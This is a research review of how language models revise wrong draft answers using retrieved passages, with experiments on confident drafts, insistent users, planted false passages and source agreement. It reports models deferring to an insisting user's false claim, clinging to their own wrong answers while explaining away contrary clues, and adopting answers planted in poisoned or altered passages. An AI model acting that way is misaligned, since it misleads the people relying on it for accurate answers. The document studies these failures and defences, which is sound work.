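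The prompt repeated the saved answer in one of three wordings. In the hedged version, the model appeared to have said "My best guess is David James, but I'm not sure." In the confident version, it appeared to have said "The answer is David James." In the insisting version, the user wrote "I'm certain the answer is David James. Please confirm it." A fourth version omitted the saved answer.

The researchers tested each version under four evidence conditions: no passages, neutral passages, partial passages from relevant documents that lacked the answer, and complete passages that included it. The complete passages were at most 3,000 words long, and the neutral and partial passages were within 10% of their length. The models had no search tool. The researchers collected one response for each of the 26,665 combinations, which covered 709 questions.

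The researchers selected only wrong drafts, so the results measure repairs and not harms.

### When the passages contain the answer

Complete passages raised accuracy over neutral ones by 87.3 points after a hedged earlier answer, 83.4 after a confident one and 75.1 when the user insisted. These gains are much larger than those in the experiments described earlier, mainly because accuracy with neutral passages was close to zero. The models had already got every question wrong from memory, and the neutral passages could not supply the answer. Keeping the complete passages fixed and changing only the earlier answer gives a more informative comparison.

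| Model, with complete passages | Right, no earlier answer (%) | Right, confident wrong answer (%) | Right, user insists (%) | Repeats confident wrong answer (%) | Repeats insisting user's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.7 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 27.5 | 49.1 |

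When a wrong answer was stated confidently, accuracy fell by two points or less for three of the models. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16 points, and by 33 when a user insisted on the wrong answer. With the confident wording, Nemotron lost 102 right answers and gained 18, and on most of the lost questions it returned to its original wrong answer.

On the 122 questions that qualified for all four models, Nemotron repeated a confident wrong answer 25 times and the other three models did so eight times in total, so an unlucky set of questions doesn't explain Nemotron's result.

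When the earlier wrong answer was hedged, Nemotron's accuracy was about 69%, only four points below its score with no earlier answer. Stating the same wrong name confidently lowered accuracy by four times as much. The researchers ran no placeholder condition, so they can't say exactly how much of the loss came from the wrong answer's content, but the small effect of the hedged version suggests that merely having an earlier turn did little damage.

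Pagadala and colleagues don't explain why Nemotron differs from the others. It may be answering without much reasoning. In a smaller test with the same models, its replies averaged eight tokens, too few to compare a passage with a draft, while Qwen3.5's averaged 676. If Nemotron answered the same way in the main experiment, that could also explain why it scored 20 points below the others even without an earlier answer.

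In that smaller test, the models read short excerpts selected to settle the question, with or without a hedged wrong answer in the conversation. Five models gave 180 responses on nine questions, half of them after the wrong answer, and none gave that answer. In a follow-up with more questions, one response in 132 did. The question asked who wrote a university article that quoted a certain researcher, whom it described at length. The excerpts named the article's author and included a biography of an unnamed person. Qwen3.5 treated the biography as a description of the person it had named earlier, attributed a clue that didn't fit to a mistake in the question, and kept its answer.

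The small test and the main one used different questions, so comparing them doesn't prove that short excerpts work better than 3,000 words of passages. Short excerpts could plausibly work better, though, because in the longer text the model has to pick out the deciding sentence itself.

One version of the instructions told the model to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and check whether the evidence supported it, but this didn't help much. Nemotron gave 29 right answers out of 72 with this instruction and 31 without it. It repeated the old error 10 times instead of 12, and abstained 13 times instead of 2.

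For a model like Nemotron, the safest remedy is probably to keep its draft answer out of the prompt, as FLARE does when it rewrites a doubtful sentence. Gemma and Qwen3.5 would gain almost nothing from this change.

### Losing an answer without repeating the error

GPT-OSS-120B lost 12.6 points when the user insisted, but it rarely accepted the user's claim. Of the 468 questions it got right without an earlier answer, it failed to answer 67 correctly. On 34 of those it said it could not determine the answer, on 19 it accepted the user's claim, and on 12 it gave some other wrong answer. Counting only agreement with the user would therefore miss most of these failures.

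This result may have a cause other than pressure. The insisting message asks the model to confirm a claim. A model that finds no support for the claim may reply that it can't confirm it, and that reply is scored as an abstention. The experiment changed the speaker, the wording and the request at once, so it can't separate their effects.

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) describes a similar shift. When a user stated a false belief, versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao sometimes moved from a right answer to uncertainty instead of to the user's answer. All three did this less often when they reasoned before answering.

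### When the search comes back without the answer

Models repeat their earlier wrong answer less often when given passages that lack the correct one, but they still sometimes repeat it. The table gives the share of responses that did, pooled across the four models and counting only responses that committed to an answer.

| Passages | Hedged earlier answer (%) | Confident earlier answer (%) | User insists (%) |
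|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 95.2 | 88.2 |
| Neutral | 58.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| Partial | 29.5 | 53.2 | 57.7 |
| Complete | 2.7 | 9.2 | 16.2 |

A model that reads neutral passages should usually say that they don't settle the question. Gemma did so in 57.8% of its responses to neutral passages, Qwen3.5 in 41.8% and GPT-OSS in 31.9%, while Nemotron did so in fewer than 1%. A confident earlier answer made Gemma much less cautious. Gemma abstained on 383 questions after reading neutral passages with no earlier answer in the prompt. When the prompt also contained its old wrong answer, stated confidently, it still abstained on 190 of those questions but repeated the error on 160.

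A draft answer in the prompt can do harm when the search fails, even if the model handles good evidence well. Gemma repeated a confident wrong answer in 0.6% of cases when the passages were complete and in 50% when they were neutral. Retrieve-and-revise systems that keep the draft unless something contradicts it will often have this problem.

A model can also repeat an error without seeing its earlier answer. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compares answers to the same questions given directly and after full written reasoning, and finds that the reasoning often leads to the same wrong answer. But this can't explain most of the repeats here. In the smaller test, when models read neutral passages and didn't see their old answer, none of them produced it more than twice in 18 responses. When Nemotron could see its old answer, it repeated it ten times.

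### Attachment to one's own answer

Other experiments also show that a model can be less likely to change an answer it can see, though the explanations differ. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other latitude. Gemma switched in 39.2% of cases when it could see its first answer, and in 85.0% when "xx" replaced that answer.

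Gemma's tendency to stick to an answer it could see disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to a different model. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma then changed its answer in 33.2% of cases with the answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models try to stay consistent with themselves. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see.

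By contrast, Pagadala and colleagues found that models repeated an error equally often, on average, whether the same hedged sentence appeared in the model's turn or the user's. Qwen3.5 repeated the error seven points more often when the sentence came from the user, and Nemotron seven points less often. Their models had search tools, and the other speaker was a user rather than another model, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, relabelling a draft as someone else's may not solve the problem.

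More switching is not necessarily better. When its own answer was hidden, Gemma 3 lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as far as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. Showing that answer brought its final confidence closer to the correct value, because its attachment to the answer partly cancelled the overreaction. The advice in this experiment was a bare claim with an accuracy figure, and models may respond differently to a passage that gives reasons.

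How strongly a model holds on to its first answer varies by model and task. *DERELAB* (2026) measures how often models keep their first answer in conversations where new information changes the correct answer. On reasoning with rules that have exceptions, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43.3% of these conversations and GPT-5-mini in 2.0%. On problems about inherited properties, GPT-5.1 did so in only 5.1%.

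Models also seem to change wrong answers more readily than right ones. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), where the user kept pushing back, models changed initially wrong answers up to 50% of the time by the fourth turn, and initially right answers about 10% of the time. This is encouraging for correction, although the new answer may also be wrong.

A model can persist with a wrong answer that did not come from its memory. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* describes a question whose clues point to Idaho and its state bird, the mountain bluebird. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 misread one clue as allowing a place outside the United States and settled on Uttarakhand in India. It then explained away mismatches with the remaining clues and answered with Uttarakhand's state bird, the Himalayan monal.

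### A user's claim against a document

When a user and a trustworthy source disagree, most models follow the source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 along with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions the models could answer. The user backed one wrong option and an outside source backed another. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin.

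*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on two question sets. In 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, a claim from a document influenced the model more than the same claim from a user. This preference was stronger after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Both results are consistent with the experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, in which three models mostly withstood the insistent user.

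Smaller models change their answers more easily under user pressure. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models, with up to 32 billion weights, on how confident climate scientists are in 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment. Mistral-7B chose the right confidence level 52.9% of the time when given only the claim, but 4.3% of the time when the user said that leading scientists disagreed. Adding the assessment's description of the evidence raised this to 38.1%, and adding its explanation of the confidence level as well raised it to 58.6%.

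Evidence protected Mistral-7B only when the text came close to stating the answer. Some Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models became more likely to yield to the user when the evidence included a section on gaps in the research, apparently because that section acknowledged uncertainty.

Training a model to resist users' suggestions could also make it less likely to accept corrections, leaving more of its own errors in place. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, Opus 5 accepted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 also followed a source described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, in a test that included questions where the suggestion was right. Prompts that told models not to defer to the user lowered both rates. In open models, removing a small set of weights that support deference to users also weakened the models'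 response to corrections from reliable sources.

The size of any such effect depends on the exact wording. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) varied evidence and pressure separately, and compared each message that applied pressure with one from the same person that applied none. Differences between Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B changed with the comparison message and the required answer format. Nemotron's 33-point loss is best read as the effect of one particular sentence, not as a general measure of how it handles insistent users.

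### Finding the page and opening it

Pagadala and colleagues also had Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for evidence themselves on 100 questions, because a model can't fail to find passages that are already in its prompt. Each search returned five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview. The model could open any listed page and had up to 20 rounds, after which the program asked for a final answer.

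Placing a hedged wrong answer in the conversation made Qwen3.5 give that answer in 10% of episodes instead of 2%, and Nemotron in 21% instead of 3%. Most of these repeats happened because the agent never read the right page. The search had found a page with the correct answer in none of Nemotron's 21 repeats and in eight of Qwen3.5's ten, but Qwen3.5 had opened the page in only three of those eight.

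Besides keeping wrong answers, the agents often failed to keep right ones. When the researchers put the right answer into the conversation as a tentative guess, Qwen3.5 finished with it in only 46% of episodes and Nemotron in 34%. Some of these failures must be episodes with no usable answer, since the scoring counts those as wrong.

Giving agents 20 results per search instead of five raised recall, the average share of each question's answer-bearing pages that appeared in the results, by 8.6 points. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0), and the agents opened those pages no more often than before. The benchmark averages nearly three such pages per question, so part of the gain in recall probably came from finding another of these pages when the agent already had one.

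The researchers then intervened more directly on a small set of questions, 25 for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. In some episodes, they put a page containing the answer at the top of the first list of search results. In others, they added either the deciding passage or a neutral one to the prompt before the agent began searching. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

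| Comparison | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right page listed first, against unaided search | +10.0 (−4.1 to 25.0) | +22.0 (6.0 to 38.0) |
| Deciding passage supplied, against unaided search | +26.0 (10.0 to 42.0) | +57.1 (42.6 to 70.0) |
| Deciding passage supplied, against neutral passage | +22.4 (7.7 to 40.0) | +51.0 (35.4 to 66.0) |

Even when the right page ranked first, the agents opened a page with the deciding passage in only 36–46% of episodes. Supplying that passage helped far more, and the comparison with the neutral passage shows that nearly all of the benefit came from its content.

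How often an agent needs to open a page depends on how much the preview shows. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior*, six agents searched the same collection with previews of up to 512 tokens. They typically opened only one to three pages per question, and the best agent answered 74.1% of the questions correctly. Longer previews may therefore be an easier fix than getting the agent to open more pages, but they take up space. Search previews filled 66–85% of the text these agents had to work with.

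### Having the answer and not giving it

Qwen3.5 was right in 44 of 50 episodes and Nemotron in 21 of 52 when the deciding passage was in the prompt from the start. Nemotron had scored 89% on the same questions and passages without a search tool. In 19 of the 51 episodes that ran to completion, it kept searching until the 20-round limit and then returned no text, even when the program removed the search tool and prompted it for a final answer. When it gave a readable answer, it was right in 21 of 26 cases.

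This failure has little to do with the earlier wrong answer. Nemotron was right in 12 of the 26 episodes without that answer and in nine of the 26 with it, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers had switched off the models' thinking in these episodes and set a lower output limit than in the 100-question experiment, so a different configuration might produce fewer empty answers. The percentages are rough because there were so few questions and only one episode per condition, and no human independently checked that the passages settled the questions.

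In *Diagnosing Search Behavior*, agents also left questions unanswered, from 0.7% of questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 38.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch, which mostly ran out of room for more text. Many of Tongyi's unfinished runs had already found a page with the answer. Once the agents had found such a page, 58–74% of their later searches returned no new relevant document.

Some apparent failures are scoring errors. Nemotron put 23 of its answers in bold type, which the scoring program couldn't read. In another check, Pagadala and colleagues gave a small model invented records. It seemed to score 154 out of 400 without an earlier wrong answer and 0 out of 400 with one, but it had answered all 800 questions correctly. The prompt had asked for a source marker, and the program treated the marker as part of the answer. The model added the marker more often after an earlier wrong answer, so it seemed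 to be sticking to the error.

Two agents with similar scores can need different improvements. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 69.2% and 68.6% of the benchmark questions correctly. Most of DeepSeek's errors came from never finding a page with the answer, so better search queries would help it most. Kimi had found such a page in slightly more than half of its errors, and in 71% of those cases it had found every page marked as containing the answer. About a fifth of Kimi's wrong answers were close to the right one in spelling or differed mainly in form, and a better scoring program might have accepted many of them.

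## What happens when the evidence is wrong?

A model that readily follows good evidence will often follow bad evidence too, so a search can make a correct draft wrong. When RARR changed NBC to MeTV, the page was accurate but the model misapplied it. A page can also be out of date, mistaken or meant as a joke. Pham and Tran (2026) recall in *Don't Pick a Winner* that in May 2024 Google's search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Both answers matched the pages it had found, which were a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article.

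False text on the right subject misleads models more than irrelevant text does. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) describes a system that lost three points of accuracy when irrelevant documents replaced 80% of its passages. When the passages supported a false answer instead, the system gave that answer on 25% of questions, and the comparison systems did so on 35–41%.

### Memory against passage

When a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, the system has to decide which of the two to believe. Suppose the model's memory is right on a share m of questions of a certain kind, and the passages are right on a share s. Assume that the two make their errors independently and never give the same wrong answer. A conflict can then arise in three ways:

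passage right, memory wrong = s × (1 − m)

memory right, passage wrong = m × (1 − s)

both wrong = (1 − m) × (1 − s)

Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the chance of each explanation once a conflict has occurred. The table does this for four invented cases. Its last column uses Pham and Tran's scoring, in which a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining earns zero, so an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

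| Memory right (m) | Passages right (s) | In a conflict, passage is right | Memory is right | Neither is right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 78% | 13% | 9% | Passage |
| 60% | 50% | 29% | 43% | 29% | No answer |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 82% | 9% | Memory |
| 90% | 90% | 47% | 47% | 5% | No answer |

If the system has to answer, it should take the passage's answer whenever s is greater than m.

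A rule fixed in advance can't adapt in this way. If memory is right on 60% of questions, always trusting it earns an average of 0.2 points per question (0.6 − 0.4), however good or bad the passages are. Always trusting the passage earns 2s − 1, where s is the share of passages that are right. That is 0.8 when 90% of passages are right and −0.5 when 25% are. Pham and Tran prove that, across situations that differ only in s, the average score of any fixed rule is a straight line when plotted against s. The best achievable score is a curve that never falls below any of those lines, so a rule that is ideal for a curated encyclopedia can be poor for the open web.

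Models take a source's stated reliability into account. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a false claim more often when it came from a more credible source, and followed a lookup tool more often when its stated accuracy was higher. But a stated accuracy is only text in the prompt, and a false page can also include text describing it as authoritative.

### FutureBench's planted answers

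*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured how often models adopt a false answer planted in a passage. Its 3,629 questions are about dated news events, 1,827 from before the models' reported training cutoffs and 1,802 from after. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length. One supported the right answer, one supported a plausible false answer, and one contained neither. The researchers also asked each model every question without a passage, and counted the question as known if the model answered correctly. Because they asked only once, some "known" answers must be lucky guesses.

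The Baseline prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct if they conflicted. The Verify prompt, which sounds more careful, told the model to check whether the passage was relevant, consistent with itself and contained enough evidence, and to decline to answer if the passage failed these checks. It also told the model to use the passage "as the primary basis for your decision", and its own knowledge only to detect obvious contradictions or unsupported claims.

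The table shows how often each model switched to the planted answer when it read the false passage, on questions about older events that it had answered correctly without a passage. Lai and Huang report the Verify results as changes, so the Verify rates in the table are the Baseline rates plus those changes. The last column is for a prompt that warns the model about misleading passages.

| Model | Known questions | Baseline (%) | Verify (%) | Warning prompt (%) |
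|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 749 | 63.2 | 79.6 | 29.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 959 | 70.0 | 82.3 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,091 | 74.1 | 89.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1,422 | 33.1 | 70.4 | 12.9 |
| o4-mini | 1,139 | 21.9 | 82.3 | 13.8 |

Even under Baseline, three of the five models gave up most of their right answers. Verify made all five worse, and o4-mini far worse. Across all the older questions, including those it didn't know, o4-mini gave the planted answer under Verify but not under Baseline on 976 questions, and the reverse happened on only six. It had answered 707 of the 976 correctly under Baseline. One of these asked whom Joe Biden picked to lead the US health department in December 2020. Given the false passage, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra under Baseline but gave the planted name, Julian Castro, under Verify.

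The checks in the Verify prompt were poorly suited to this kind of error. A fluent false news report passes all of them because it is relevant, is consistent with itself and contains an answer. None of the checks requires the model to compare the claim with its own answer, and the prompt instructs the model to rely on any passage that passes.

To separate the effect of checking the passage from that of giving it priority, Lai and Huang tested a prompt that told the model to prefer the passage in a conflict, without checking it. On 902 questions about recent events, this prompt gave the highest rate of false answers for all five models tested. With o4-mini, the rate was 82.3% under Baseline, 97.3% with passage priority alone and 95.6% under Verify, so the priority rule raised the rate and checking lowered it only slightly. With Llama 4 Maverick, checking lowered the rate by more than the priority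 rule raised it, so the rate was lower under Verify than under Baseline (79.2% against 90.7%). The prompts also differ in other wording, so these estimates of the two effects are approximate.

Verify also reduced accuracy when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages about older events fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer. On 186 questions, it answered correctly under Baseline with either passage, but under Verify it accepted the false passage and declined to answer when given the true one.

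From memory alone, GPT-5.1 answered about 78% of the older questions correctly but only 4.6% of the recent ones. On recent events, the models adopted 72–94% of the planted answers under Baseline. Calling this a failure seems harsh, because a model that knows nothing about an event can't tell a well-written false report from a true one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted fewer planted answers under Verify (60.9%, against 71.6% under Baseline), but almost entirely because it declined to answer more often. Its accuracy with true passages fell by more, from 71.6% to 56.0%.

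Lai and Huang also looked at 31 of the recent questions that o4-mini had answered correctly both without a passage and under Baseline, but wrongly under Verify. One asked when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. The model had correctly given 14 October 2025, then switched to the planted date, 10 October 2028. The researchers asked all 31 again, telling the model to state what it knew, judge whether the passage agreed, and then answer. It gave the false answer in 27 cases, without mentioning its earlier answer or pointing out a conflict. The model had already failed on these questions, so 27 in 31 doesn't estimate how often this happens in general. But it does suggest that a model can't always report what it knows once a false passage is in its prompt, which is a good reason to save a closed-book draft before searching.

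Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and graded the answers, and no human checked the grades. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of the grades in a sample of 200, and the effects on known questions are too large for grading errors to explain.

### Warning the model

The warning prompt said that the passage might be deliberately misleading and that the model's own knowledge took precedence. Among the questions about older events where Verify had replaced a right answer with the planted one, the warning restored the right answer on 546 of 552 for GPT-5.1 and 611 of 707 for o4-mini. When the passages about older events were true, accuracy with the warning stayed within one point of Baseline for every model.

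On the 902 recent questions, the warning helped o4-mini less. The model still adopted 75.2% of the planted answers, and its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. A bigger danger for a correction system is a model that is confidently wrong. The prompt describes passages that contradict the model's knowledge as "likely wrong", which instructs the model to reject the passages that could correct its draft. Average accuracy over all true passages can hide this problem.

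### Weighing both answers and showing both

Pham and Tran's system is meant to estimate the quantities in the calculation above. The language model first writes short notes on what it knows about the question, once normally and five times with random sampling. A small trained model rates each note's reliability, partly by how many of the six runs produced it. The language model then writes an answer that includes both the retrieved information and its own knowledge, in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y."

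If the task calls for a single answer, another small model estimates each candidate's chance of being right. Pham and Tran trained it on data in which 25% of the retrieved contexts were right. The user states the share π expected in their own setting, and the system adjusts the odds of any answer that came from the context:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [0.25 / 0.75]

Suppose the system gives the context's answer a 40% chance of being right, which is odds of 2 to 3. If the user expects 75% of contexts to be right, this multiplies the odds by 9, to 6 to 1, or 86%. The system would withhold the answer at 40% and give it at 86%.

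The researchers tested the system on GRACE, their own benchmark, which keeps each question fixed and varies whether the facts supplied with it are right, incomplete, wrong, or a mixture of right and wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B, the system scored 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best of the other methods. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. Most of the advantage came from questions where the supplied facts were incomplete, wrong, or mixed. When the facts were wrong, the Qwen version scored 17.9, compared with −63.9 for a single prompt that let the model use both the supplied facts and its own knowledge.

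Writing the notes seems to help a great deal. When the context was wrong but Qwen could answer from memory, it was right 8.2% of the time with the single prompt and 67.0% with the notes. The notes come from a separate step before the model answers, whereas o4-mini had to state its knowledge and answer in one reply. That difference may explain why the single reply worked so badly for o4-mini.

The method needs a value for π, which a real user would have to guess. In the tests of different mixtures, the researchers set it to the true share. The system's estimates were also poor on unfamiliar material. On ClashEval, a test in which 89% of the documents contain altered facts, the Llama version gave its answers an average 49% chance of being right, but only 18% were. It scored −29.1, better than most other methods but worse than one that ignored the documents (−9.5). On questions about housing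 law, where Qwen's answers from memory were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 and the single prompt scored 11.4. The scores don't show whether people make better decisions when they see both answers.

### Making the conflict visible

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TCR (Transparent Conflict Resolution), which measures the conflict with three scores: how closely the passage matches the question's topic, how factually consistent the passage is with the question, and how well the model could answer from memory. Small trained components turn these scores into extra input for the model. Developers can inspect the scores, but users see them only if the developer displays them.

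With TCR, the model replaced its own answer with the passage's in about 42% of cases when the memory score was below 0.3, and in 4% when it was above 0.7. The model therefore usually keeps its confident answers, whether they are right or wrong.

The evidence on whether TCR helps with false passages is conflicting. Ye and colleagues report that it cut the rate at which misleading passages override the model's answers by 29.3 points. But in their results table, the rate for Llama 3 8B on one test rises from 19.5 with an ordinary prompt to 61.9 with TCR, and the column is marked as lower is better. Either the column is mislabeled or TCR made the problem worse. Pham and Tran retrained TCR for Llama 3.1 8B and found that it scored about −41 on GRACE's wrong contexts, compared with −19 for the single prompt. They had to repair the released code and were testing a competitor's method, but their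 result agrees with the table as labeled.

### Decoding that favours the evidence

Another remedy changes how the model picks each word. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, run the model twice at every step, once with the passage and once without, and combine its scores for each possible next token:

final score = (1 + α) × score with passage − α × score without passage

The weight α sets how strongly the method pushes the answer towards the passage. Suppose the model scores Becerra 2.5 and Castro 2.0 after reading the false passage about Biden's nominee, and 3.0 and 0 without it. With α = 0, the model answers Becerra. With α = 0.5, Becerra's final score is 2.25 and Castro's is 3.0, so the model answers Castro, the name planted in the passage.

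FIDES uses three measures of the model's output and internal state to make α larger for tokens where the two runs differ most, such as names and dates. Yu and colleagues tested it on deliberately altered passages and counted an answer as a success if it followed the passage. FIDES did best in all 18 combinations of model and question set. With Llama 3 8B on altered Natural Questions passages, it followed the passage 88.2% of the time, compared with 70.2% for standard RAG.

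In these tests, a false answer counted as success. That standard suits someone asking what a contract states, but not someone who wants the truth. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES can follow wrong evidence and doesn't check facts.

Pham and Tran tested AdaCAD, an earlier method of the same kind, by supplying wrong contexts for questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer from memory. The single prompt gave wrong answers 19.9% of the time and AdaCAD 69.7%. With right contexts, AdaCAD had the highest score of any method they tested. AdaCAD sets α by how much the model's predictions with and without the context differ. On wrong contexts, the average α was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). The size of the difference can therefore show that a conflict exists, but not which side is right. FIDES uses this difference as one of its three measures,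 so it probably shares the weakness.

### Agreement between independent sources

A passage's accuracy can't be confirmed from the passage alone, so a system can require several sources to agree. This also offers some protection against people who publish or alter pages to mislead search systems. Suppose two sources are each right 70% of the time, make their errors independently, and give the same wrong answer in one-fifth of the cases where both are wrong. They agree on the right answer in 49% of cases and on a wrong one in 1.8%, so an answer they share is about 96% likely to be right. If the second source copied the first, the shared answer is only 70% likely to be right.

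ReliabilityRAG, from Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), has the model answer from each passage separately and keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. Ties go to the group the search engine ranked higher. If the contradiction detector never erred, this would remove every altered passage as long as fewer than half were altered. The proof for an imperfect detector assumes that at most a fifth were altered. In tests reported by *SilentRetrieval* (2026), taking a majority vote among answers from separate passages cut the rate of planted answers from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and 31.4% with ten.

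Voting among models fails when most of the evidence is wrong. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) had three models answer from the same documents. Their average agreement was 0.94 when no documents were altered, 0.84 when 80% were, and 0.96 when all were. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out the contradiction, but two smaller models outvoted it.

Copied reports are a more ordinary problem. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. They also asked models to judge false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reprints. Microsoft's phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims when a note explained that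 the reprints came from one source, but it also rejected true claims that carried the same note.

Splitting text from one source into several records can increase its influence on a model, even when the wording stays the same. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) found in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that this raised the text's influence on four open models by 10 to 33 percentage points. Many retrieval systems cut web pages into passages, so they may be increasing a page's influence by accident.

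Repetition doesn't seem to help when the evidence is true and nothing contradicts it. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave small models up to five documents about fictional events. Extra copies and paraphrases of one document didn't significantly improve the answers, but documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post, raised correctness by 17–47%. The study tested how well models find an answer in varied text, not whether they can reject a false one.

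Requiring two separate sources can mean rejecting many true claims. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which half of the true claims came from a single source and each copied lie appeared in ten reprints. A rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate sources let in 50% of the true claims and 57% of the lies. Their copy detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but it had a 57% chance of missing at least one in ten, and a missed reprint looks like a second source. Adding the rule to a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time cut the accepted lies from 12% to 8%, and the accepted true claims from 90% to 44%.

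Removing detected copies and letting a model judge what remained worked better. On real articles with inserted claims, this cut the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9%, but the share of true claims it accepted also fell by 2.4 points. For Llama 3.2, the share of copied lies accepted fell to 7%, and the share of true claims fell by 10 points. When a model had reworded the copies and added invented details, phi4 still accepted 34%. Neither approach can detect two sources that coordinate on a lie without copying each other.

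A closed-book draft isn't fully independent of the web, because the model may have learned its answer from the same pages the search returns. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. If a common error is in both the training data and the search results, the draft and the passage will agree, and a system that looks for conflicts will keep the wrong answer.
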